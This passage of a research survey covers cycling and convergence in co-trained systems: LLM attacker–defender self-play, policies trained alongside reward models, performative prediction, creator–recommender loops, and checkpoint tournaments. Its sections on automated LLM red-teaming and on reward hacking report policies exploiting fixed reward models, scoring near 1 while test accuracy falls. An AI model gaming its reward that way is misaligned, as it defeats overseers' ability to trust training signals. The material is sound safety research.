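Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, introduce Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender and a separate classifier judges the outcome. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives an answer the classifier judges safe to every prompt. If some prompt got an unsafe answer, the attacker could use that prompt every time, and the defender would do better by refusing everything. They note that the theorem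 doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium.

The runs lasted 200 training steps. The defender started weak and improved steadily, while the attacker's success declined. The environment was less reactive than it sounds, because a penalty pulled the model towards its initial checkpoint and half of the defender's prompts came unchanged from a fixed dataset.

Liu and colleagues evaluated the finished models on fixed benchmarks and against three outside attack methods, and found substantial improvement. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, for example, the success rate of disguised harmful prompts on one benchmark fell from 16.9 to 8.0 percent. These results make it unlikely that the defender had forgotten how to handle broad classes of attack.

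The evaluation didn't include the attacker's earlier checkpoints, so it could have missed a narrower cycle. The defender might have learned to resist the attacker's latest tactic while becoming vulnerable again to one from 100 steps earlier. The training curves might not show this, because they plot results against the current opponent, averaged over three runs.

The variety of attacks did differ clearly. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used the same tactic in 86 percent of its attacks, while with self-play no tactic exceeded 30 percent. This makes sense because one successful tactic is enough against a fixed opponent, but an adapting defender makes any favourite tactic less effective. Varied attacks at one moment don't rule out a cycle, though, because in a cycle the mix would change over time.

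Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained separate attacker and defender models in alternating phases of ten steps, for up to 500 steps in total, or at most 25 phases each. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, they report that the attacks became less varied. Both sides' rewards fluctuated before levelling off, and the team chose the defender from the start of the plateau.

The fluctuations could have been part of a cycle, but the reported tests can't show whether they were. The main results come from one co-training run per setting, and the evaluation used standard benchmarks and did not retest old attackers. The plateau is also ambiguous, because the rewards measure only play against the current opponent.

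The detailed evidence for the loss of variety comes from a different set-up, in which Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three attackers for 200 steps against a fixed opponent, GPT-4.1. The attackers' loss of variety agrees with what Liu and colleagues saw against a frozen defender, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when the defender adapts.

The same experiment shows why the usual entropy measure can mislead. It measures variety in the choice of each *token*, a word or part of a word. A bonus for higher entropy raised the final value from 1.02 to 1.60 and made the wording more varied, but the attacker still relied on a narrow set of approaches, and its success rate fell from 84 to 73 percent. A second method kept entropy stable and left the variety of attacks essentially unchanged. Token entropy can therefore hold steady or rise while the attacker's strategy collapses, and presumably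 while it cycles.

Co-training can also stall when one side is too strong. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started both models from scratch, the defender dominated because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. They avoided this by training the attacker first, so that its attacks succeeded often enough for the defender to learn from them.

### Training a policy with its reward model

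A reward model can also change during training. Developers often keep it fixed while they train the *policy*, the model that writes the answers. The policy may then learn to produce answers that score well without being good, which is known as *reward hacking*. Updating the reward model can close such loopholes, but it might reopen old ones, and the policy could return to exploiting them.

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) updated both the policy and the reward model at every step while training on 10,000 mathematics problems. They used batches of 512 and made ten passes through the data, or about 195 steps. For comparison, they trained another policy with the same reward model kept fixed.

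The policy with the fixed reward model started to fail around step 120. Its training reward jumped to almost 1 while its accuracy on MATH500, a set of test problems, dropped. A policy based on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 54.6 percent before training to 29.7 percent with the fixed reward model, but rose to 58.1 percent with the updated one. The failure wasn't a cycle, because the policy was exploiting a reward model that never changed.

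In Cooper, a rule-based program compared the policy's answers with the known solution, and the reward model learned to give each answer that passed a higher score than a deliberately spoiled version of it. The program missed many correct answers, but in a preliminary test 345 of the 360 it accepted were right. Because the program always checked against known solutions, the standard for a good answer stayed the same throughout training, whatever the policy did.

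Hong and colleagues didn't go back and score answers from earlier policies, so they couldn't have seen an old loophole reopen. During the run, however, the reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed within half a percentage point of 89.7 percent, and the policy's test accuracy improved steadily. A large cycle in either model's competence would probably have shown up in these measurements, at least if a full cycle took fewer than 195 steps.

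*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) has a much weaker anchor. It trains one model both to answer questions and to write *rubrics*, lists of criteria for judging the answers. A small, fixed judge model scores the answers against the rubrics. Training switches between the two tasks every 50 steps, and answering gets 500 steps in total, or ten turns.

Training the rubric writer requires pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. The main configuration assumes that a current answer is better than one the model wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier, without checking this for each pair. If the model moved from style A to B to C and back to A, the labels would rank B above A, C above B, and A above C. Every change would be labelled an improvement even though the model had returned to where it started, and the rubric writer would be rewarded for criteria that favour the newest answers.

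There is no sign that this happened. The final model averaged 69.3 percent on twelve benchmarks, compared with 67.5 percent for a policy trained on rubrics from the untrained model. The rubrics also changed mostly in one direction, with the average criterion growing from 59 to 112 characters. But Li and colleagues used the old answers only as automatic losers, rather than comparing them with new ones on their merits. In their tests, changing the switching interval or the age gap between answers changed the final average by less than 1.5 points. These scores are from the end of training, so they can't show whether the model cycled earlier.

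Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, found drift in a related set-up. Their model learned to write programs and used its own attempts to learn to compare and repair them. They trained it for six rounds and tested every checkpoint on unseen problems, which shows the dynamics better than testing only the final model.

Between the first round and the sixth, the share of training problems solved rose from 59 to 70 percent, while the score on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 problems, fell from 79.9 to 77.4 percent. The model also moved steadily further from its starting point. After five rounds, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was about 34 times that of a model trained only on whether its programs passed their tests. The fall on HumanEval amounts to about four problems in a single run, so it could be chance, but the growing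 distance is harder to attribute to chance. Six rounds would reveal only a short cycle, because a longer one would look like drift until the model turned back.

The most useful test design in this area comes from research on agents in *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In the systems they studied, a policy trains together with a *skill bank*, a collection of written instructions that it consults during a task. They saved policies from different points in a training run and tested each one with the final skill bank and with altered versions of it. They used the same set of banks for every policy, so any change in results from one policy to the next came from the policy itself.

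In five of six settings, later policies were significantly more sensitive to at least one kind of alteration. In one case, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered the success rate by 10.9 percentage points, from 50.3 percent. The policy had come to depend on the exact partner it trained with, much as the generator and discriminator in *ROAD* adapted to one fixed mixture of features. Feng and colleagues altered only the final bank. Running the same test with banks saved earlier in training would show whether the policy had lost the ability to work with them, and whether it later regained that ability.

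## Recommenders and predictors that change the data they learn from

The public can also be a reactive environment. For example, a navigation app forecasts the travel time on a road. If the forecast is high, drivers take other routes, and traffic on the road moves faster than forecast. When the company retrains the app, it uses travel times that the app's forecasts influenced.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, study this kind of loop. A prediction is *performative* if it changes the outcome it is about. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people react to a model with parameters θ. Each retraining then picks the model that does best on the data its predecessor brought about:

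θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

A fixed point of this process is *performatively stable*, because retraining on its own data returns the same model.

### When retraining settles

Whether retraining settles depends on three numbers:

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data. If the parameters change by a distance d, the data shift by at most εd, measured as the average distance the data points would have to move.
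- β is the *smoothness* of the loss. If a data point or the parameters move by some distance, the loss gradient changes by at most β times that distance.
- γ is the *strong convexity* of the loss. The loss curves upwards at least this much in every direction, like a bowl.

Retraining converges from any starting point if ε < γ/β. Take two models whose parameters are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the gradients of the two new losses differ by at most βεd. Because each loss has curvature at least γ, a gradient change of that size moves the minimum by at most βεd/γ. One retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the update is a *contraction*, so it has exactly one fixed point and every run converges to it.

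In Perdomo and colleagues' example of failure beyond this limit, the forecasts drift upward forever instead of cycling. The outcome is 1 + εθ when the forecast is θ, and the loss is the squared error, for which β and γ are equal. At ε = 1, a first forecast of 0 leads to forecasts of 1, 2, 3 and so on, because each forecast raises the outcome.

Two of their other examples do cycle. In one, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0. Because of the jump at ½, no finite ε bounds how strongly the data respond to the forecast. In the other, the loss is linear instead of bowl-shaped, and retraining alternates between 1 and −1 however weakly the predictions influence the data.

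The sensitivity ε measures the size of people's reaction but not its direction. Outcomes of 1 + εθ and 1 − εθ have the same ε, but when ε exceeds the limit, forecasts drift under the first and alternate under the second.

They also simulated a lender that retrains a credit-scoring model. The starting data were real records of 18,357 people, but a formula determined how applicants adjusted three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Retraining converged within a few rounds when these features were hard to change and failed to converge when they were easy to change. In a version with only two features, the run that failed to converge oscillated. As in the preference-training example, the theoretical conditions for convergence were stricter than necessary. A variant that takes one gradient step per deployment converged at the smaller settings of ε, although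 none of them met the condition for that variant.

A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance before anyone predicts it, and each percentage point by which a prediction exceeds 50 raises the true chance by a fifth of a point. The stable prediction is 75 percent, because making it raises the true chance to 75 percent. But the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 83 percent, even though it raises the true chance to only 77. Exaggerating reduces the error because it makes the outcome more one-sided and so easier to predict.

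### A worked example with one number

Suppose the travel time on a road averages m − kθ minutes when the app forecasts θ. The fixed point is m/(1 + k), and each retraining multiplies the forecast's deviation from it by −k. The table uses m = 39, 40 and 41 for the three values of k, so the fixed point is always 20 minutes. In the last column, the company moves the forecast only halfway to the new fit.

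| Retrainings | k = 0.95 | k = 1 | k = 1.05 | k = 1.05, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 10 | 9.5 | 19.75 |
| 2 | 29.0 | 30 | 31.0 | 20.01 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 10 | 8.4 | 20.00 |
| 14 | 24.9 | 30 | 39.8 | 20.00 |

The error changes sign at every retraining for all three values of k. Its size halves in about 14 retrainings at k = 0.95, stays constant at k = 1, and doubles in about 14 retrainings at k = 1.05. After only three retrainings, the three runs would be hard to tell apart in real traffic data.

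The halfway step works so well because it multiplies the error by (1 − k)/2. At k = 1.05 this is −0.025, so each retraining cuts the error by a factor of 40.

At k = 1.05 the fifteenth full retraining would forecast a travel time of −0.8 minutes, so the straight-line response has to break down at some point. If the app limits its forecasts to between 0 and 40 minutes, they eventually alternate between 0 and 40. This is a limit cycle because every starting forecast except exactly 20 leads to the same alternation.

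*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how to measure the feedback from three successive models. In the first column, the forecast changes by −19.5 and then by +18.5, a ratio of −0.95. The company could use this ratio to calculate the fixed point and deploy it immediately. Real data make this harder. If limited data put each new fit off by about a minute, the ratio is typically off by about 0.07, enough to confuse −0.95 with −1.05.

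### Several predictors sharing one population

Suppose drivers use three apps, each with k = 0.4, and the travel time is m minus the sum of the apps' effects. Each app would converge quickly on its own. If all three retrain at the same moment on the same traffic, they make the same forecast from then on, and each retraining multiplies their shared error by −1.2, so the error grows and alternates in sign. If they take turns instead, the error falls by about half with each full round of retraining. A company that tested its app alone, or knew only its own influence on traffic, wouldn't predict the growing error.

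*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) proves that such systems can become chaotic. In its model, all the predictors forecast the same outcome, such as a price that falls when investors act on high forecasts. Each predictor divides a fixed total weight among the available features and updates this split with a form of the multiplicative weights algorithm. For given levels of influence on the outcome, the predictors all converge if they learn slowly enough. But at any fixed learning rate, chaos can occur once their combined influence is large enough, even with only two features.

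The proof concerns *Li–Yorke chaos*, in which there is an uncountable set of starting points such that any two runs started from them repeatedly come arbitrarily close but never stay together. This can also happen with a single predictor if its influence is large enough. Adding predictors can raise the influence to that level even if no one changes their method.

This chaos comes from the size of the steps. In Piliouras and Yu's model, the predictors' gradients all derive from one convex function, so the potential-function argument rules out cycles when the steps are infinitely small. The more the predictors influence the data, the further finite steps overshoot. The results are theorems and simulations about a simple linear population, so they show how competing forecasters could affect a market, but not that any real market behaves this way.

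### Creators with no stable choice of content

Creators also react to recommenders. They choose what to publish based on what the recommender shows, and their choices determine what it can show next.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, use a small game to show that creators may have no stable choice. The table follows their example, with topics and numbers added. Two creators each pick a topic, and each entry is how satisfied a user would be with that topic.

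| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Politics** | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Sport** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Music** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the platform shows each user the better of the two available items, sport beats politics by two users to one, music beats sport, and politics beats music, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose one creator starts with politics and the other with sport. The first switches to music, the second to politics, the first to sport, the second to music, the first back to politics and the second back to sport. After these six moves, both are covering their original topics again.

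The platform's average satisfaction score wouldn't reveal the cycle. The two creators always cover different topics during the cycle, and any two topics give the three users a total satisfaction of 2.3. Only the user who gets 0.5 changes. Users are better off in the cycle than at the equilibrium, where both creators pick topics at random. At the equilibrium, the creators would choose the same topic a third of the time, and total satisfaction would average 2.0.

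Rules other than showing everyone their favourite can have the same problem. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that no recommendation rule can guarantee a stable choice in every such game if it always shows something and meets a short list of fairness conditions. One condition is that a user's favourite must be more likely to appear than the other items. Rules that pick items at random in proportion to satisfaction also fail to guarantee a stable choice.

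Their solution is a rule that sometimes shows no item. It shows each item with a probability equal to its *Shapley value*, the average amount by which adding the item improves the user's best option, over all orders in which the items could be added. A user with options worth 0.9 and 0.5 sees the better one 65 percent of the time, the other 25 percent, and neither 10 percent. In the example, each creator gets 1.15 views on average if they cover different topics and 0.7 if they cover the same one. Neither can gain by switching between topics the other doesn't cover, so the cycle disappears. However, 23 percent of visits end without a recommended item. The rule gives every such game a potential function, so any series of improving moves must end.

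If no combination of items is stable, some creator can always gain by switching, so creators who keep making best responses never stop switching. If the list of possible items is finite, they must eventually return to an earlier combination.

Real recommenders often represent users and items as points in a continuous space. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) prove in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* that a stable choice may not exist there either, even with two creators in a plane. In a simple case, three users are equally spaced around a circle and each is shown the nearer creator. The second creator can always find a position that wins two of the three users, wherever the first one is. The creators can't both have two users at once, so one of them always has a reason to move.

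In the model of Hron and colleagues, making recommendations more random reduces what a creator can gain by changing their content. With enough randomness, and unless users' tastes cancel out on average, there is a near-equilibrium in which all creators make the same content for the average user, so the stability comes with a loss of variety.

Creators may also compete on quality, which takes effort. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022) proves that, in its model of this effort, there is never an equilibrium in which each creator settles on a single item. If two creators tie, one can win by trying slightly harder, and if one is clearly ahead, it can reduce its effort and still win. There are equilibria in which creators choose at random, and in the symmetric ones their choices spread over infinitely many kinds of content. Content that keeps changing therefore isn't evidence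 of a cycle, because it would keep changing at equilibrium too. In a cycle, the changes would repeat in the same order.

Other models do settle, such as the one in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (2024), where creators reach stable choices when they earn rewards for engagement instead of exposure. In a simulation in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024), five creators made small changes by trial and error and kept those that raised their rewards. There were five users, one in the centre and four around it. The best arrangement, one creator per user, was also an equilibrium, but the creators never found it. Two stayed near the central user, and one stayed between two outer users, neither of whom was served well. When the platform halved the reward for serving the central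 user, the creators spread out. Creators who make only small changes can thus get stuck in a poor arrangement, while larger changes might have kept them moving.

### Feedback that reinforces and feedback that corrects

The best-known feedback loops in recommenders reinforce themselves and tend to end in lopsided steady states rather than cycles. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) surveys loops in which popular items get more exposure and so become more popular, or in which users see more of what they already agree with.

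In their model of polarisation, a user's opinion is a number between 0 and 1. The platform shows content at 1 to users above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else, and each item moves the user's opinion a fixed fraction of the way towards its own position. A user who starts at 0.51 ends up near 1, and one who starts at 0.49 ends up near 0.

Reversing the rule turns this into a cycle. Suppose a platform tries to balance people's views by showing content at 0 to users above 0.5 and content at 1 to the rest. If each item moves a user's opinion a tenth of the way toward the content, this correction eventually makes the opinion alternate between 0.47 and 0.53, which hardly matters. The swing is much larger if the platform's estimate of the opinion is nine steps out of date, because the platform keeps pushing the same way long after the user has crossed the middle. The opinion then swings between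 about 0.19 and 0.81, with 28 steps per cycle.

Hardt's formula describes both kinds of feedback with one parameter, b. If the outcome is a stable component plus b times the prediction, each retraining multiplies the error by b. In the traffic example, b = −k.

| Feedback b | What retraining does |
|---|---|
| Below −1 | Alternates with growing swings |
| Between −1 and 0 | Alternates with shrinking swings |
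| Between 0 and 1 | Approaches the fixed point from one side |
| Above 1 | Runs away in one direction |

Popularity bias therefore needn't be permanent. If 90 percent of an item's clicks reflect its predicted appeal and 10 percent its quality, b is 0.9, and an undeserved early lead halves in about seven retrainings. If b is 0.99, halving the lead takes about 69 retrainings, and the slow decline could easily be mistaken for lock-in.

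The distinction also affects the remedy. Moving only halfway to the new fit fixed the traffic example at b = −1.05, but at b = 1.05 it only slows the growth from 5 percent to 2.5 percent per retraining. Hardt shows that a large enough penalty on the size of the predictions makes retraining converge in either case, although to a rescaled version of the stable component. This rescaling changes the predicted numbers but can preserve the order of items in a ranking.

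When a language model trains on a mix of real text and its own output, the feedback is positive but below 1. In Hardt's analysis, if 10 percent of the data are fresh each round, the gap between the model and the real distribution halves in about seven rounds. If developers also keep all the old data and add new data in the same proportions, halving the gap eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. Neither case produces a cycle. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out the sampling errors that can degrade models repeatedly trained on generated text.

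Some reinforcing loops change who is on the platform. In another example from De Pasquale and colleagues, users who get no recommendation leave, and newcomers resemble those who remain. One group starts with 495 of 1,000 users and has a 40 percent chance of a recommendation per round, compared with 50 percent for the other group. Ignoring random variation, its share falls to about 26 percent after ten rounds and 11 percent after twenty. Creators can leave too, and a niche creator who has quit may not return when the platform changes its ranking. Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, find a similar lock-in among creators who stay. In their model, a recommender that greedily maximises user satisfaction makes creators' opinions cluster.

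Self-reinforcing loops can occur alongside corrective ones. A topic may gain from its own popularity for weeks until users tire of it or too many creators cover it. A short record would show only the rise, which would look like drift.

### Seasons, fashions and outside events

A retrained model can also oscillate regularly because its environment does. Hardt proves that if the environment varies periodically and the feedback is weak enough for retraining to converge in a constant environment, every run approaches the same repeating path, which looks exactly like a limit cycle on a plot.

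In the traffic example, let k = 0.5, so that the error would halve with every retraining if nothing else changed. Let m alternate between 33 in winter and 27 in summer, with one retraining per season. The forecasts settle into alternating between 26 and 14 minutes. The summer app, trained on winter data, forecasts 26 minutes when the trip takes 14, and the winter app, trained on summer data, forecasts 14 when the trip takes 26. The seasons alone would move travel times by 6 minutes, but the feedback doubles the swing to 12, so both contribute to the cycle.

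The length of the cycle can help to separate the two. If the company retrains twice as often, a yearly pattern still takes a year, while the alternation at k = 1 takes half as long. This test fails if the delay comes from the users. Suppose the app retrains weekly, but drivers respond to the forecast from three weeks earlier. The error then changes sign every four weeks, and retraining daily wouldn't shorten the cycle much because the drivers cause most of the delay. Delay also weakens the halfway step, which still works at k = 1.05 but takes about 12 weeks to halve the error.

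Recommenders face many such patterns. De Pasquale and colleagues mention a news platform that gets more sports readers at weekends and more political readers around elections. Fashions are harder to deal with because they follow no calendar. A style can rise and fall because people copy one another and then get bored, whatever the recommender does, and the recommender will follow it. A single event, such as a tournament or a scandal, produces a rise and a return to normal that can look like one period of a cycle. Several repeats with a steady period would be better evidence, although a seasonal pattern would produce those too. The most direct check is to hold the environment fixed, which is rarely possible with a live population.

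### What platform data can add

The evidence for cycles in recommenders comes from theorems and simulations. The evidence that creators react to recommenders is better. Hron and colleagues recall that in 2018 the head of BuzzFeed warned that a change to Facebook's main feed was boosting junk and divisive content. They also recall that negative political messaging in Poland increased after the same change. These are reactions to a single change, though, and a cycle would also require the platform to respond and creators to return to their earlier content.

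Yao and colleagues ran a three-week experiment on a large short-video platform. Across hundreds of topics, how often the platform showed a topic had a correlation of 0.2 with the number of new videos about it. They take this as evidence that the platform can influence creators. But the correlation is weak, explaining about 4 percent of the variation, and it doesn't establish which came first. More videos about a topic also give the platform more to show, and an outside event could raise both numbers. Three weeks is also too short to observe a cycle that takes months.

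Ordinary A/B tests, which give different versions of a recommender to different users, don't solve this problem. As Hron and colleagues point out, a platform can't easily assign creators to separate groups, because the same creator's videos reach users in both. Creators also take time to adapt, so a test may end before they react. A change that sets off a cycle could therefore look like an improvement in the test.

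Research has done little to fill this gap. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, reviewed mathematical models of recommenders and found that most are designed to predict or control effects on society, while much less work covers monitoring real interactions. Most models also treat viewers and creators separately. A model that holds either group fixed would omit a cycle that runs from viewers to the recommender to creators and back.

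## Testing checkpoints against one another

Unlike a recommender's past users, a past opponent in a game is easy to bring back, because a saved network plays just as it did during training. Anyone who has kept enough checkpoints can therefore test directly whether old strategies are returning.

We can't answer that question from the score against the current opponent, because both players change between one score and the next. A player's score can fall even while the player improves. In the main experiment of Simione and Nolfi's *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019), which used simulated predator and prey robots, the predators' scores against current prey fell over the course of evolution, even though the predators were getting better at catching any given prey.

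### Building and reading the table

Two scores are comparable only if one of the players is the same in both. The remedy follows from this:

1. Save copies of both sides at regular intervals during training.
2. After training, play every saved copy of side A against every saved copy of side B, with learning switched off.
3. Put the results in a table, with A's checkpoints as rows and B's as columns, both in order of training.
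4. Read down each column to see how successive versions of A do against one fixed opponent, and along each row to see how one version of A does against successive opponents.

In self-play, the rows and columns are the same set of checkpoints. Each entry in the made-up tables below is the percentage of games that A wins. In the first table, both sides improve steadily.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | B6 |
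|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 50 | 36 | 24 | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| **A2** | 64 | 50 | 36 | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| **A3** | 76 | 64 | 50 | 36 | 24 | 15 |
| **A4** | 85 | 76 | 64 | 50 | 36 | 24 |
| **A5** | 91 | 85 | 76 | 64 | 50 | 36 |
| **A6** | 95 | 91 | 85 | 76 | 64 | 50 |

In the second, both sides cycle through four styles. Each style usually beats the one before it and breaks even with the one two steps away.

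| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | B6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 50 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| **A2** | 90 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| **A3** | 50 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| **A4** | 10 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| **A5** | 50 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| **A6** | 90 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 50 |

The training curve is the diagonal from top left to bottom right. It stays at 50 in both tables, but the other entries differ. When the learner improves steadily, the numbers rise down every column and fall from left to right across every row. When it cycles, the 90s and 10s form diagonal bands, and the fifth row repeats the first.

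Averaging each row would hide the bands, since any four neighbouring entries in a row of the second table average 50. Bader-Natal and Pollack make this objection to averaging results by generation in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*. A flat average shows a lack of progress but doesn't distinguish a cycle from a standstill.

### From ancestral opponents to the master tournament

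Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced the first version of this method in 1995, for simulated pursuers and evaders that evolved together. They played the best individual of each generation against the best opponent from that generation and from every earlier one. Each result became a shaded cell in a triangular "current individual versus ancestral opponent" (CIAO) plot. Cliff and Miller also drew the ideal patterns they expected, with a smooth gradient for progress and diagonal bands for cycling.

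Nolfi and Floreano added games against later opponents. Their *master tournament* plays every generation against every opposing generation, so the results fill a whole square, equivalent to two of Cliff and Miller's triangles joined along the diagonal. With it, they found that their later robots did no better on average than earlier ones.

A table can also show when a side forgot something. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon evolved two populations of simulated block creatures that competed for a cube. In one run, a champion from about generation 110 could beat every champion they sampled from the other population across all 500 generations. Its own population still replaced it with a newcomer that did even better against the current opponent, and within about ten generations the population was losing to creatures that the old champion could beat.

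### Why irregular cycles are hard to see

Real plots rarely look like Cliff and Miller's ideals. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) found 22 published examples. Eight showed progress, four showed a lack of it, and ten had an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles that they call a tartan pattern, but none had regular diagonal bands.

To find out what the tartan pattern means, they evolved rock-paper-scissors players, whose strategies they could check directly. In their first study, a player was a set of three probabilities, so small mutations made small changes in play. The populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations, and the plot had diagonal bands that became clear after some blurring and sharpening.

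In the second study, each player was a small program that chose its next move based on the opponent's last one. Most mutations now had either no effect or a large one, so the time needed to find a counter-strategy varied. The best players on one side were stuck on rock against paper from generation 23 until they found scissors in generation 37. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, which made the plot look like tartan.

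Diagonal bands appear only if the opponents that beat a player are always about the same number of generations away. If some strategies last longer than others, that distance varies and the bands break up into rectangles. For example, if both sides play rock from generation 50, A switches to paper at 55, and B switches to scissors at 60, the plot has a rectangle of draws five generations by ten.

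In the third study, Cartlidge and Bullock chose parents at random, regardless of how well they played. The strategies changed without direction, and the plot was again tartan. A tartan pattern is therefore consistent with both an irregular cycle and random change, and can't by itself show which one occurred. Some researchers, including Nolfi and Floreano, had taken such patterns as support for cycling. Nolfi and Floreano had also watched their robots return to the same strategies, which is better evidence.

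Cartlidge and Bullock recommend checking the order of specific events. They marked each generation in which the best player in A mostly played paper or the best player in B mostly played rock. In the irregular cycle, whenever B switched to rock, A later switched to paper, although A also switched to paper twice when B hadn't switched to rock first. The random run had no such order, and knowing one side's strategy didn't help to predict the other's. The same check is possible in other systems where the strategies can be named, such as the cluster a GAN's generator is producing or the tactic an attacker model prefers.

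### Progress against whom?

A clean gradient can mislead as well. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, distinguishes three meanings of "progress". In each case, new players do better than their ancestors did, but against different opponents:

- *Local progress* is improvement against the current opponents.
- *Historical progress* is improvement against all the opponents met so far.
- *Global progress* is improvement against all possible opponents, including those never met.

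A cycle can consist entirely of local progress. Historical progress rules out a return to old weaknesses, but it doesn't imply global progress. Suppose a run has produced three opponents, and the new player beats all three while its ancestor beat only two. The new player has made historical progress, but its ancestor might still beat more of the thousands of opponents the run never produced.

Miconi cites an experiment in which Nolfi and Floreano evolved some robots against all earlier champions. These robots became better than ordinary ones at beating their own past opponents. Yet in some settings they lost to robots that had evolved without this extra practice.

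In a more detailed test using the block creatures, Miconi and Channon matched champions from two independent runs, each against the 150 champions sampled from the other three populations. Several champions from one population had beaten every opponent sampled from their own run. Two of them also beat nearly all of the 150, but others with the same perfect record did much worse. Another population had some champions that were unbeaten in their own run, but it was clearly weaker in the wider test than a population from the other run that had none.

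Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, compares the mistake to testing a classifier on the data used to train it. A master tournament only partly avoids this. It includes later opponents that a player never met, but they descend from opponents that the player's ancestors did meet.

Opponents from independent runs make a better test set. They still don't represent all possible opponents, because runs that use the same method and kind of network may share weaknesses.

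### Four algorithms on one task

Simione and Nolfi measured both historical and global progress in runs of 150,000 generations, with five runs per method. Ordinary co-evolution, which tested every robot against every current opponent, showed no evidence of either. Their new Generalist method evolved robots against ten of the 80 opponents at a time, then discarded the robots that did poorly against all 80. Predators from the end of these runs scored about 0.25 against current prey but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The test of global progress used later opponents from the same runs, so it was weaker than a test against independent opponents.

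Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, ran the stronger test. They compared four methods on simulated wheeled robots in an arena three metres square. The predators tried to touch the prey as soon as possible, and the prey could move slightly faster than the predators. Each method had ten runs, each with a budget of 75 billion simulation steps.

To measure historical progress in one predator-prey experiment, researchers saved robots at the start and after each of ten equal phases, then played them against one another in a master tournament. To compare the methods against unfamiliar opponents, they picked the best predator and the best prey from the last 40 generations of each run and played all 40 predators against all 40 prey. Scores run from 0 to 1. A predator scores more for a faster catch, and the prey's score is 1 minus the predator's.

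| Method | Opponents used in training | Average predator score | Average prey score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Random past champions from the same run | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | Past champions, minus some that others outclass | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | Random past champions from ten populations | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | Some current opponents, with the rest kept for testing | 0.572 | 0.720 |

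Generalist did significantly better than the other three for both predators and prey. Archive* also beat Archive, while the difference between Maxsolve* and Archive could have been due to chance.

All four methods made historical progress overall, but only Generalist did so in every phase. With the other methods, the final robots' scores rose steadily against older and older opponents only for the most recent three to five phases, and the pattern was uneven further back.

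The master tournament tables average ten runs, so they could hide cycles in the same way as the averaged preference-training curves. The comparison also has no group with ordinary co-evolution, so it shows which remedy worked best on this task but not how much any of them helped.

### Why one rating isn't enough

Developers often summarise a table of results with Elo ratings, which give each player a single number. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, its predicted win rate is

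1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the first made-up table, ratings that rise by 100 points per checkpoint reproduce every entry. In the second, the first four checkpoints of each side make up one lap. All eight win half their games overall, so Elo gives them the same rating and predicts 50 percent for every pairing, including those where the true win rate is 90 or 10 percent.

Elo ratings are more misleading if each new checkpoint plays only the one before it, as can happen in self-play. If each style beats the previous one 90 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 382 points, a player that cycles through the four styles would gain about 1,500 points per lap and end each lap exactly as strong as it began.

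Adding a cyclic term to the rating fixes this. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed such a term in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. Besides a rating r, each player gets a pair of numbers, and the odds that v beats w are given by

log(odds) = r(v) − r(w) + v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

The last two terms are the payoff in the disc game. They reproduce the second table if every checkpoint has the same rating and the four styles are a quarter turn apart on a circle of radius 1.48. The cyclic term is then 2.2 between neighbouring styles, which gives win rates of 90 and 10 percent, and zero between opposite styles, which gives 50 percent. The checkpoints go round the circle when plotted in order of training.

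The extra numbers can also fit noise in real results, so a path that circles several times in the same direction is more convincing evidence of a cycle than a good fit.

### Training a fresh opponent

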